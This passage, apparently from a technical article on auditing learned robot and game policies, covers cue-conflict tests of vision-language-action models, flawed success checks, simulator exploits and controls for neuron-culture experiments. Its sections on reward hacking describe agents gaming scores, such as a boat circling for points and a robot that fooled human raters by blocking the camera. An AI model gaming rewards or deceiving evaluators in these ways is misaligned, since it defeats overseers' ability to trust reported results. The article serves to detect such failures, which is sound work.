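| π0.5, "do something" (Zhan and colleagues) | 48% | 56% | 11% | 73% |
| π0, "do something" (Zhan and colleagues) | 29% | 43% | 2% | 30% |
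| π0 modified, "do something" (Zhan and colleagues) | 79% | 96% | 5% | 69% |

In every row, Goal has by far the lowest score because all ten of its tasks share one scene, so without a readable instruction the policy can only guess. If it always does the same task, it succeeds in one episode out of ten. On Object and Spatial, the policy can identify the task from the image. The image also narrows down the task on Long, where the scenes vary.

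Object is the suite where π0's score is hardest to interpret. The instruction there adds nothing to what the picture provides, yet π0 lost more than half its successes when the instruction was replaced with "do something". The bottom row is for a version of π0 that Zhan and colleagues altered to amplify the instruction's effect on the actions relative to the image's. It scored 96% with the same useless sentence. The task was therefore possible from the picture, and π0 may have failed most of those episodes because the words were unfamiliar, not because it needed the original instruction. A drop after removing an input shows that the policy reacts to the input, but not that it extracts the right information from it.

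Fei and colleagues also gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction and found that its success on Object hardly changed. Among the other suites, the 2025 preprint reports a large fall only on Long, but Xie and Alanwar write that the same study found the policy lost most of its success on Goal. Every row of the table above is closer to Xie and Alanwar's account.

### Making two cues disagree

The clearest test is a cue conflict, in which the auditor gives the policy two familiar cues that call for different actions and observes which one it follows. Psychologists use this method to study how people combine sight and touch. On LIBERO, the auditor starts the episode in the scene of task A and gives the policy the instruction for task B. An earlier benchmark, LIBERO-CF, introduced this design to test whether policies respond to instructions that contradict a familiar scene.

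Xie and Alanwar ran 21,350 such episodes and controls with OpenVLA-OFT, and another 5,400 with π0.5. Their procedure was as follows:

1. They started each episode from one of LIBERO's stored initial states for task A.
2. They chose a task B that the robot could also do in that scene. Each Goal scene allows nine such tasks and each Object scene five. Spatial allows none, because all its tasks share one goal.
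3. They gave B's instruction at one of six levels: the original sentence, a paraphrase, the sentence with 30% of its words deleted, its content words only, random letters, or nothing.
4. They stopped the episode when the conditions for *any* task in the scene held, and recorded which task it was.

On Goal, OpenVLA-OFT did the instructed task in 97% of episodes with either the original sentence or a paraphrase. The rate was 74% with content words only, 67% with words deleted, and 10 to 13% with random letters or no text. The record of completed tasks shows that, with random letters or no text, the policy did one default task, such as turning on the stove, and succeeded only when that was the requested task.

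On Object, the same type of policy kept to the scene's own task, as described earlier, at all six levels. The clean sentence named another object in view, but it had no more effect than random letters.

The amount of information in the training data accounts for this contrast. Let V be the first camera image, L the instruction and A the demonstrator's actions. The most that the instruction can add to a prediction of the actions, once the policy has seen the image, is

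I(A; L | V) ≤ H(L | V)

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing L reduces uncertainty about A when V is already known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. On Goal, ten instructions are equally likely in the one scene, so H(L | V) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Training pushes a policy to fit the recorded actions, and on Object, where H(L | V) is zero, a policy can fit them perfectly without using the instruction.

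Redundancy explains why a policy can ignore the instruction, but not whether it will. π0.5 was trained on the same suite and still did the requested task in 28% of the swapped Object episodes. Xie and Alanwar also tested the explanation directly. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on Goal twice, once with a small square in the corner of every training image, in a color that identified the task. The square made the instruction redundant, as the layout does on Object. If redundancy were enough to make a policy ignore the instruction, this policy should have learned to follow the square instead.

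The policy did not learn to rely on the square. When the square and the sentence disagreed, it followed the sentence in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the control policy, which had trained without squares. When the sentence was unreadable, it did the task indicated by the square in 7 to 8% of episodes, compared with 3 to 6% for the control. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the base model's existing ability to read instructions, which let the policy fit the data well enough without learning to use the square. A designer therefore cannot tell from the dataset alone which of two redundant cues a policy will use, and has to test the policy with the cues in conflict.

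Their swaps on Goal used instructions that the policy had trained on in the same scene. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, instead wrote 59 new tasks for LIBERO's existing scenes, changing only the instruction and the success check. They checked in the simulator that each task was physically possible. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

| What the new instruction changed | Tasks | Success |
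|---|---|---|
| The action, such as opening a drawer instead of moving a bowl | 3 | 31.7% |
| Which type of object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| Which of two similar objects, by its position | 5 | 11.0% |
| Where to put the object | 13 | 0.0% |

The zero comes from 260 episodes in which the robot had to carry a familiar object in a familiar scene. Hou and Zhao report that it never changed its destination. Many of the new tasks are variants of the Spatial suite, where every demonstration ends at the plate, so training on that suite does not link the words for a destination to where the arm goes. On the tasks with a new object, success ranged from 0% to 80%, and they suspect that the successes came from requests that happened to match a trained pattern.

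The 97% and the 21.4% are both fair descriptions of π0.5 because they measure different abilities. The model can tell apart ten instructions it has practised in one scene, but it cannot reliably follow a request that combines known words in a way that is new to that scene. An auditor should state which ability a test measured before saying whether a policy follows instructions.

### When the instruction overrides the camera

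In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction can also lead a robot policy away from what its camera shows, although the experiments described so far might suggest that policies rely too much on their cameras and too little on their instructions. The researchers tested six VLAs on five Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed, rather than whether the episode succeeded.

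In an official Object episode, the scene's usual task, the named object's position in the demonstrations, and its current position all indicate the same spot on the table. Zhang and colleagues separated these cues with two tests from LIBERO-PRO.

| Test | Scene's usual task | Named object's place in training | Named object's place now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official episode | Spot 1 | Spot 1 | Spot 1 |
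| Swap the target with another object | Spot 1 | Spot 1 | Spot 2 |
| Keep the scene, request another object | Spot 1 | Spot 2 | Spot 3 |

When the target traded places with another object, five of the six models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the target's old position. π0.5 usually did so too, but it reached the moved target in 42 of 200 episodes. Either the scene or the instruction could have sent the arms to the old position, and this result alone doesn't show which.

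In the test with a new request, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to spot 1, as if the request had not changed. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to spot 2, where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scene but another object now stood. The request did control where these models moved the arm, but they went to a remembered location instead of searching for the object.

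This may explain why π0.5 completed neither task in 42% of Xie and Alanwar's swapped Object episodes. If the arm went to the requested object's old location, it would pick up the wrong object or nothing, and the success check would record neither task as complete. Checking only task completion cannot identify this error, which is why Zhang and colleagues logged the gripper's position.

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether π0.5 had lost track of the moved object or had located it and gone elsewhere. The instruction can influence the model's actions directly or through its effect on how the model processes the image. They blocked one of these routes at a time in episodes with a moved target. For this experiment, they did not count reaches to a spot that was also another task's training location, which left the intact model with 29 reaches in 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image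 reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

The model was therefore using its camera to find the object, and the direct effect of the sentence interfered with this. This can't be seen in the official scenes, where the object was in the place the model remembered, so π0.5 still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. Blocking that route didn't solve the problem, since the arm still missed the object in 136 of 200 episodes when it had been moved.

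Whether a policy neglects language or vision thus depends on which cues occurred together in its training data and on what the model could do before that training. On the Object tasks, the scene, sentence and location always agree, so a policy can fit the demonstrations using any of them. OpenVLA-OFT learned to rely on the scene, and the π models mostly on the sentence. Both can score above 98% on the official test.

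### Acting on a speed the camera can see

The same approach works for quantities that vary smoothly, such as speed. In *SWEEP-Bench* (Honda, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm handles objects on a moving conveyor belt in 80 tasks, each tested at 13 speeds from 0.10 to 0.40 metres per second. The arm should wait longer when the belt is slower. The demonstrations cover the speed range evenly, and a scripted controller that knows the object's position and velocity succeeds in at least 80% of episodes at each of four speeds across that range. Each test scene stays the same at all 13 speeds, and the simulator pauses while a model computes its next actions, so a large, slow model has no disadvantage.

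A policy that had learned one typical delay would do best at middle speeds. Suppose an object enters 0.5 metres from the point where the arm can grasp it, and the policy always closes the gripper after 2 seconds. At 0.25 metres per second, the object arrives in 2 seconds, as the gripper closes. At 0.10 metres per second, it takes 5 seconds, so the gripper closes 3 seconds early. At 0.40 metres per second, it takes 1.25 seconds, so the gripper closes 0.75 seconds late.

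To test for this pattern, Honda and colleagues fitted one straight line to the success rates below 0.25 metres per second and another to those above it. With β as the slope of each line, the peak score is

P = min(β_slow, −β_fast)

P is positive only if success rises with belt speed on the slow side and falls on the fast side. Six of the eight fine-tuned models had a clearly positive P. A slow belt leaves more time to act, so difficulty alone would not lower success at the slow end.

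The failures fit the explanation. Honda and colleagues labelled a sample of them by hand for the six models. At the slowest speed, 48% of all episodes failed because the arm acted before the object arrived. At the fastest, 69% failed because it acted after the object had passed. When they trained π0.5 only on speeds from 0.30 to 0.40, it succeeded in 39% of episodes at 0.40, compared with 19% for the version trained on the full range with three times as much data. The peak had moved with the training speeds, as it would for a policy that learns an average.

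A single image doesn't show how fast an object is moving, so some of these policies may have lacked this information. Honda and colleagues retrained each model with two past frames, taken 0.1 and 0.2 seconds earlier, to address this.

| Model | Current frame only | With two past frames |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 46.1% | 40.5% |
| Cosmos Policy | 32.1% | 41.6% |
| π0-FAST | 30.4% | 31.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 21.8% | 21.3% |
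| OpenVLA-OFT | 19.4% | 13.9% |
| VLA-JEPA | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| DynamicVLA | 12.0% | 51.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 9.5% | 35.9% |

Three models gained a great deal, and the other five gained at most one point. The frames did contain the speed, since a small network could estimate it from two of them with an average error of 0.010 metres per second. An auditor who had checked only that a policy receives past frames would not have known whether it uses them. On a real conveyor, giving π0.5 the belt speed as a number raised its score from 31 to 80, so it had more trouble reading the speed from the images than moving the arm in time.

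The overall average would also have hidden the problem. With past frames, π0.5 averages 40.5% and Fast-WAM averages 35.9%, but π0.5 does best in the middle of the range and Fast-WAM does best at or near the slow end.

### Coins and paddles

Reinforcement learning produces similar failures even without demonstrations to copy. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published a cue-conflict test with CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent runs past obstacles and earns its reward by touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the right end" earned the same reward. For the test, the researchers placed the coin at random. The agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but it often passed the coin and continued to the end of the level.

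Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. Agents that died or got stuck had lost the ability to play, while agents that missed the coin and reached the end could still play but were pursuing the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralisation. Goal misgeneralisation became rarer as they moved the coin in a larger share of training levels. A designer who wanted to know what the agent was learning could have separated the coin from the end of the level before training.

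Most robustness tests make a task harder, so a lower score may only mean that the new task is difficult. Delfosse and colleagues instead made Atari games easier. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can learn to track the paddle instead of the ball, and its score does not reveal this. In one simplified version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. This should make the game easier for a player who watches the ball, but trained agents did much worse. Across a range of such simplifications, agents lost much of their score while human players coped.

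If making the game easier lowers performance, difficulty can't be the cause, but unfamiliarity could be, because the network may never have processed an image with the paddle in that position.

### Shortcut or weak generalisation

The main objection to all these tests is that a lower score on inputs unlike the training data may show only that the skill is narrow, as Jiang and colleagues argued about LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. In LIBERO's sample scene file, the bowl's centre starts within a square 0.05 units wide. Zhou and colleagues found that OpenVLA and π0 fail completely once an object has moved more than 0.2 units, four times that width. A person who had only ever reached within a few centimetres of one spot would easily reach 20 centimetres away, but expecting the same of a policy is a judgement about how widely a skill should extend, which the official score doesn't measure.

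The most direct reply is to keep the changes inside the training range. SWEEP-Bench does this, because every belt speed it tests occurs in the demonstrations. So does the audit in which Jiang and colleagues resampled block positions in another benchmark, CALVIN. Swapped instructions meet this standard fully on Goal, where the policy was trained on every instruction in the same scene. They meet it only partly on Object, where the instruction and the scene each appeared in training, but never together.

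Making the change in steps also helps, because a single extreme setting produces a dramatic result but reveals little about its cause. Zhan and colleagues masked a growing share of the words in each instruction with a placeholder, and the table gives π0's success at each step.

| Words masked | Object | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| 20% | 90.2% | 74.8% |
| 40% | 75.0% | 33.0% |
| 60% | 51.0% | 10.0% |
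| 80% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Empty instruction | 41.2% | 4.6% |

On Goal, success falls steeply as the instruction loses information, and ends below the 10% that a policy would get by always performing the same default task. On Object, masking 80% of the words lowers π0's success by about 85 points, while an empty instruction lowers it by only about 58, though it contains even less information. The placeholders themselves must therefore be disrupting the model. An auditor who had tested only the 80% level might have concluded that π0 depends on language to find its target on Object.

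Recording which wrong action the policy took is often the most useful step. If unfamiliar inputs had simply confused the policy, it should fail in many different ways. An Object scene has six possible tasks, its own and the five that Xie and Alanwar could swap in. A policy choosing among them at random would do the scene's own task about 17% of the time, but OpenVLA-OFT did it 97 to 100% of the time. It moved competently to a real object and completed a task other than the one requested. Similarly, the CoinRun agent clears every obstacle but runs past the coin, and the conveyor arm is early on slow belts and late on fast ones.

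Such a record can still mislead, because a policy that can't interpret its input may fall back on whatever it did most often in training. On Goal, both OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 obeyed readable instructions in 97% of episodes, but carried out one familiar task when given gibberish. The gibberish episodes alone would wrongly suggest that the policies ignore their instructions. A habitual action is strong evidence of a shortcut only if the policy could have read the cue it failed to follow. Before attributing a policy's behavior on Object to a shortcut, an auditor should therefore show that the same policy responds to the same kind of sentence in another scene, as Xie and Alanwar did by running both suites.

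## Checking the reward, the success check and the simulator

A policy can watch its cameras, obey its instructions and correct its movements, and still pass without doing the task. The reward may pay for something else, the success check may accept an unfinished job, or the simulator may allow a movement that real physics would not. To find such passes, an auditor examines the scoring and the physics as well as the policy:

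1. *Read the success check as code.* The auditor lists states that satisfy it without the task being done, then tries to produce them.
2. *Search for high-scoring episodes and watch them.*
3. *Compare automatic verdicts with human ones.* The report then gives the share of passes that were false.
4. *Rerun winning policies with different physics*, such as a smaller time step or a second physics engine.

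### What the code accepts

Designers usually test a success check on demonstrations of the task done properly. RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, keeps a starting state only if a scripted demonstration from that state passes the check. This shows that the check accepts one good solution, but it doesn't test how the check handles a learned policy, which may stop halfway or finish in another way.

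Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited 142 tasks from the RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo benchmarks. A language model wrote down what each instruction requires and, separately, what the success check's code tests. Where the two differed, it proposed a state that the check might misjudge and wrote a short program to produce that state in the unmodified simulator. A second model, which was not given the code, then judged pictures of the scene.

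One RoboTwin task is to place an object on a stand. The success check requires the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and both grippers to have received the command to open. It does not test height or contact. In a staged episode, the robot held a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand and sent the open command. The episode counted as a success on the next physics step, while the mouse was still in the gripper.

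Of the model's 568 guesses, 183 produced the predicted verdict. A review of the pictures ruled out about two-thirds of those, and after merging duplicates, Song and colleagues counted 61 defects in 49 tasks. Two human annotators confirmed all 61. The model made at most four guesses per task, so the checks may well have other defects.

| Fault in the success check | False passes | False failures |
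|---|---|---|
| Omits a condition in the instruction | 17 | 0 |
| Accepts too large a region | 10 | 0 |
| Gives its verdict before the objects settle | 3 | 0 |
| Reads a stand-in for the physical state, such as a gripper command | 10 | 6 |
| Adds a condition the instruction does not mention | 0 | 15 |

The balance of false passes and false failures varies by benchmark. In RoboCasa365, 17 of 18 defects are false passes, such as counting a straw that lies across the rim of a cup as inside it. In RoboDojo, 9 of 12 are false failures. RoboTwin has 20 false passes and 11 false failures.

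An auditor can do the same by hand by finding the line of code that tests each phrase of the instruction, then the phrase that justifies each line. An earlier manual audit, which Song and colleagues cite, found 22 bugs in LIBERO, its variants and three other benchmarks, including some that let a robot pass tasks without grasping anything.

### Watching the highest scores

Reading the code will not reveal every way to exploit a reward that accumulates over an episode. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the game gives no points directly for progress. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect racing, so it included the game in an internal benchmark of racing skill. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each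 time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps meant to guide learning. Such a reward can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based, meaning that each reward equals the change in some measure of the state, such as distance along the course. With a potential-based reward and no discounting, a boat that circles back to where it started receives a total shaping reward of zero for the loop.

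A repaired score needs the same inspection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts, describes how Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored the height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored how high the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now did nearly ten times better, and only watching them revealed why. Each was a long pole with a heavy head. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot up into the air.

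If a benchmark records only success or failure, the auditor can't use the highest scores to choose which runs to watch. They can instead watch the fastest successful runs, those with the least contact between robot and object, and those in which an object moves unusually fast. They should also watch a random sample of ordinary successful runs.

A policy can also fool human viewers. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained policies by reinforcement learning, using a reward model fitted to human choices between pairs of short clips. OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), shows a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators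 judge depth. Auditors should watch from at least two angles for the same reason.

### Rewards for staying alive

Some rewards pay a policy simply for keeping the episode going. This happens in adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D(s, a) that action a in state s came from the demonstrator. A common reward for the policy is

r(s, a) = −ln(1 − D(s, a))

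which is never negative. Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and always outputs 0.5. Every step then pays −ln 0.5 = 0.693, whatever the policy does. If each later reward counts for γ times the one before, an episode of T steps is worth

0.693 × (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 27.4 if the policy falls over after 50 steps and 69.3 if it stays up for 1,000 steps. The reward therefore strongly favors staying upright, even though it contains no information about the demonstrator.

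*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports this experiment on Hopper, with the discriminator fixed at 0.5 and no demonstrations. The policy scored about 1,000, which is roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning scored. Like Ant, Hopper gives a bonus for staying upright, so standing still for all 1,000 steps could account for nearly all of that score.

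In a task with a finish line, the same reward favours never finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner instead goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of both records, so the best possible discriminator gives it D = 1/2 and a reward of 0.693. The step to the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's record and a quarter of the learner's, so it gets D = 2/3 and a reward of 1.099. The step back gets nothing. With γ = 0.99, the returns are

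- demonstrator: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78
- learner: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

The detour earns 37% more than a perfect imitation. A reward of ln D, by contrast, is never positive, so a policy can increase its total reward by ending the episode early.

As a remedy, Kostrikov and colleagues propose having the discriminator also score the state after an episode ends, so that finishing can earn its own reward. On tasks where a simulated arm had to reach or push a block, the always-positive reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, and the repaired method learned quickly. An auditor can check any imitation result by retraining with a constant in place of the learned reward. To support a claim of imitation, the original result must beat the score from this retraining.

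### Comparing verdicts with human judgement

How often a flawed check affects published scores depends on which states trained policies reach. Song and colleagues repaired the 61 defects and scored the same episodes with the old and new checks. The repaired checks measure contact forces instead of gripper commands, test the conditions stated in the instruction, and require success to last one second. The table shows some of the results.

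| Policy and benchmark | Original success | Repaired success | Passes that were false | Failures that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, RoboTwin | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 46.2% | 42.3% | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| GR00T N1.5 with 30% of the data, RoboCasa365 | 37.7% | 33.8% | 12.2% | 1.2% |
| Rex-M1, RoboDojo | 35.5% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| VPP, RoboDojo | 30.0% | 39.1% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

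The ranking of the policies stayed the same on all three benchmarks, but the gap between VPP and Rex-M1 shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9. Results on individual tasks changed far more. In the bell-clicking task, the original check passed a gripper that stopped above the bell without touching it. Under the repaired check, π0.5 lost all its successes and X-VLA fell from 95% to 20%, while LingBot-VA kept all of its successes. These figures may understate the number of premature passes, because the robot kept moving after the original check passed it and could still complete the task.

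A small human review is enough to put an upper bound on the rate of false passes. If reviewers watch 59 randomly chosen passes and find no false ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 5%, by the formula given earlier for controllers that pass every test episode.

A real robot has no simulator state to read, and an automatic success check may rely on the robot's joint sensors, which do not show where the object ended up. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) reproduces this problem in simulation by recording both the result of such a check and the object's true position.

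Researchers increasingly use vision-language models to judge whether a robot's attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these models on 2,197 robot attempts with known outcomes. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures) of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. The models did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to predict success.

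Not every judge errs in that direction. *OSCAR* (2026) checked its judge on 50 successful and 50 failed real-robot clips. It recognised 66% of the successes and 90% of the failures, and the paper concludes that it under-reports success. That depends on how often the robot succeeds. With a true success rate p, the judge reports

0.66p + 0.10(1 − p)

If the true success rate is 50%, the judge reports 38%, which is too low. If the true rate is 10%, it reports 15.6%, which is too high, and 58% of the reported passes are false. The judge overstates any success rate below about 23%, so an auditor should publish its false-positive and false-negative rates as well as the overall agreement, which was 78 out of 100 here.

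Training a policy on a judge's verdicts makes the judge's errors worse, because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever the judge wrongly approves. A judge's accuracy on ordinary episodes is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on episodes from a policy trained on its verdicts. In a nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the reward from a vision-language model rose during training although the policy never succeeded. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found the same pattern to be the main failure of general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, while its own specialised reward model failed more often by giving too little guidance. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of individual errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, which gave 5 out of 5 to a robot still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was meant to put it on, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had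 opened a drawer as instructed.

### Rerunning with different physics

A simulator advances in small time steps, and each step adds an error. Lehman and colleagues recount that some of the swimming creatures Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s gained speed from this error by twitching small body parts. His simulator used the Euler method, which treats velocities and forces as constant during each step. For a part that oscillates like a weight on a spring at ω radians per second, the simplest version of the method multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²h² in every step of length h, when the energy should stay constant.

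| Swings per second | Time step | Energy after one second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 1.1 times the original |
| 5 | 0.01 s | 12,000 times |
| 5 | 0.001 s | 2.7 times |

A simulator fault that gives creatures free energy can go unnoticed until a search finds it, because slow movements gain almost nothing from it. A smaller time step removes most of this energy, so a creature that depends on it slows down, while one that swims by pushing against the water should keep about the same speed.

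In a later simulator for soft robots, creatures with fewer cells got longer time steps, and evolution produced tiny creatures whose lowest cells sank into the floor between steps. The engine pushed the cells out, and the repeated pushes made the creatures vibrate across the ground. Nick Cheney and colleagues fixed this by setting a minimum body size, adding damping and changing how the simulator chose its time step.

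Designers can look for exploits before releasing a benchmark. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, ran several learning algorithms on every task in the suite. They revised each task until the physics was stable, they could see no way to exploit it, and at least one algorithm solved it correctly. They put tasks that no algorithm solved in a separate set. They tested with learning algorithms because people cannot play these tasks as they can Atari games, which had more than ten person-years of human testing. This method finds only the exploits that those algorithms reach, so it is worth repeating when stronger algorithms appear.

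Simulator errors can also determine the outcome of an episode when the policy isn't exploiting them. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, studied RoboTwin tasks in which a robot puts an object into a thin-walled container. The physics engine, PhysX, sometimes reported an overlap of about 2 cm between a can and a basket that were not touching. It removed the overlap within one 4-millisecond step, which threw the can out at up to 22 metres per second. When the researchers placed the can at 300 positions in the basket without a robot, PhysX threw it out in 91% of cases, while another engine, MuJoCo, did so in 5%.

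Most of these errors hurt the policy, but some helped. LingBot-VA succeeded in 216 of 260 episodes on five such tasks. An ejection or similar jolt occurred in 40 of its 44 failures and in 19 of its successes. An episode with an ejection can still succeed, for example if a can flies out and lands back in the basket. Zhou and colleagues replayed these 59 episodes with the same actions and a limit on how fast the engine could separate objects. In the replays, 21 of the failures became successes and 10 of the successes became failures. The corrected total is 216 + 21 − 10 = 227 successes, which raises the success rate from 83.1% to 87.3%. Reporting only that gain would hide the 10 original successes that depended on the simulator's error.

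The replay is informative because the limit applied only to the affected object, from 0.1 seconds before the jolt to 0.2 seconds after it. Keeping the limit on for whole episodes changed the task, and success on one task fell from 90% to 50%. As a control, the researchers applied the short limit to 133 episodes without a jolt, and no outcome changed. After they corrected the fault in the engine, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before.

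For a larger change, such as a new physics engine, replayed actions would drift as they did in DexArena, so the winning policy should run in closed loop. It may do worse only because friction or contact differs from what it was trained on, so the auditor also runs a controller known to do the task as intended. If both do worse, the new physics is probably harder. If only the winning policy does worse, the auditor should look more closely at its episodes.

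Automatic flags also need human review. On the RoboLab benchmark, Zhou and colleagues flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes because an object kept moving with an open gripper. They checked 20 of the clips by eye and found the object stuck to the gripper or passing through it in 10. Some errors barely affect the score. In LIBERO, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states place objects partly inside the floor or table, but π0.5 succeeded in 96.2% of episodes from those states and 94.8% of episodes from the others.

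### Success without human-like muscle use

Even when the scoring is correct and the physics is sound, passing a task can support weaker conclusions than people draw from it. *MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests policies on 22 tasks with a simulated human body driven by 416 muscles. Many patterns of muscle activity can produce the same movement, so for three tasks the paper compares the simulated activity with electromyography (EMG), a recording of the electrical activity in human muscles. The table shows results for a policy that imitates human motion, before and after Ou and colleagues trained a second network to correct its actions.

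| Task | Success before | Success after | EMG correlation before | EMG correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (average of three muscles) | 100% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Running | 90% | 100% | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Stairs | 0% | 100% | 0.51 | 0.52 |

On stairs, a policy that always failed matched human muscle activity about as well as one that always succeeded. Success is therefore evidence that the simulated body can climb stairs, but not that it climbs them as people do.

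The correlation is a lenient measure because Ou and colleagues rescale each muscle's signal and shift it in time to give the best match, which removes differences in strength and timing. Choosing the best shift also raises the correlation between unrelated curves. An auditor should check how high the correlation is for a recording from the wrong muscle before calling 0.52 moderate agreement.

In the same study, language models adjusted the weights of human-written reward terms during training, which is a more limited task than writing a reward from scratch. The simulated body stayed up for an average of 417 steps with fixed weights, 360 with weights set by GPT-6 Astra and 247 with weights set by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both models reduced tracking error and muscle effort, so whether they improved the reward depends on the measure.

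In an earlier version of the experiment, each update could change a weight by at most 20%, but the weights still grew over time. Ten increases of 20% multiply a weight by 6.2, and the reward can rise by that factor with no change in behaviour. To compare the two models, Ou and colleagues fixed the total size of the weights. Anyone who lets a model set the reward should judge the result by a score that the model cannot alter.

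### When an unexpected solution is valid

Some surprising solutions are valid. Tassa and colleagues count running backwards or sideways as a solution to their humanoid tasks, which are about speed and posture. To separate such cases from false passes, the auditor can ask whether a person who has read only the instruction would accept the result, whether it still works with a different time step or physics engine, and whether the behaviour shows the claimed ability. Reviewers should answer these questions without knowing which policy produced the episode.

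The twitching swimmers fail because their speed disappears when the physics is more accurate. Krcah's falling poles obey the physics, but they don't jump. The boat in the lagoon stays within the rules of its game, so its score is valid evidence that it can collect points, but not that it can race. In one RoboTwin episode, π0.5 put a stapler on a mat and let go, but the check recorded a failure because the stapler was turned by 5°. The instruction didn't mention an angle, so the solution is valid and the check is wrong.

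A valid solution can still defeat the purpose of a benchmark. Sims wanted to evolve creatures that walk, and he scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. Tall, rigid bodies evolved that fell over instead of walking. He changed the test to give each creature time to fall before the measurement began, so that falling no longer raised its score.

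## Controls for neurons grown in a dish

When living neurons play a game, software turns the game into electrical pulses and the cells' activity into moves. The software may also do part of the playing itself. Before crediting the neurons with a score, an auditor has to find out how much of it the software, the electrical stimulation and the experimenters' choices could produce without the neurons.

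Some of these experiments produced good behaviour without learning. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (Yaron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the field back to an "animat in a Petri dish", a simulated animal that cultured neurons steered. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* (Chao, Bakkum and Potter, 2008) notes that some early animats avoided obstacles or followed objects "deterministically and without learning". Their designers had connected sensors to cells and cells to wheels in a way that already produced the right movement.

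### Where a false pass can enter

The loop has four parts, and each can produce a score that people then attribute to the cells.

1. *The encoder turns the state of the game into pulses.* It may also compute part of the answer. In DishBrain, the Pong system of Kagan and colleagues, the pulses encode the ball's position relative to the paddle. The software has therefore already worked out whether the ball is above or below the paddle, and the cells only need to pass this on to the correct motor region.
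2. *The decoder turns spikes into actions.* It may mistake a stimulation pulse for a spike, in which case the ball signal moves the paddle directly. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*, a review of the field, describes decoders that simply count spikes and others that use machine learning. A decoder of the second kind can learn the game itself.
3. *The stimulation changes the cells, whatever it encodes.* Yaron and colleagues cite work suggesting that cultures fire in bursts because they receive so little input, and that weak long-term stimulation could change this. A score may rise because the pulses have altered the cells' general activity.
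4. *Someone chooses the electrodes.* If experimenters or an algorithm try several arrangements and keep the best, the score may improve without any change in the cells.

The DishBrain pilot study had both the second and the fourth problem, and the fourth led to the discovery of the second. On chips without cells, every arrangement of motor regions that the selection algorithm tried should have performed equally well. But the algorithm's choices on those chips made Kagan and colleagues suspect that stimulation pulses were leaking into the recordings, and further tests confirmed it. Running a selection procedure on a chip without cells is an easy way to find such leaks.

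The main experiments used the layout that the algorithm had picked most often. This selection could have favoured high scores, but the chips without cells used the same layout, so any layout that raised Pong scores from electrical noise alone would have raised their scores too.

### What the DishBrain controls rule out

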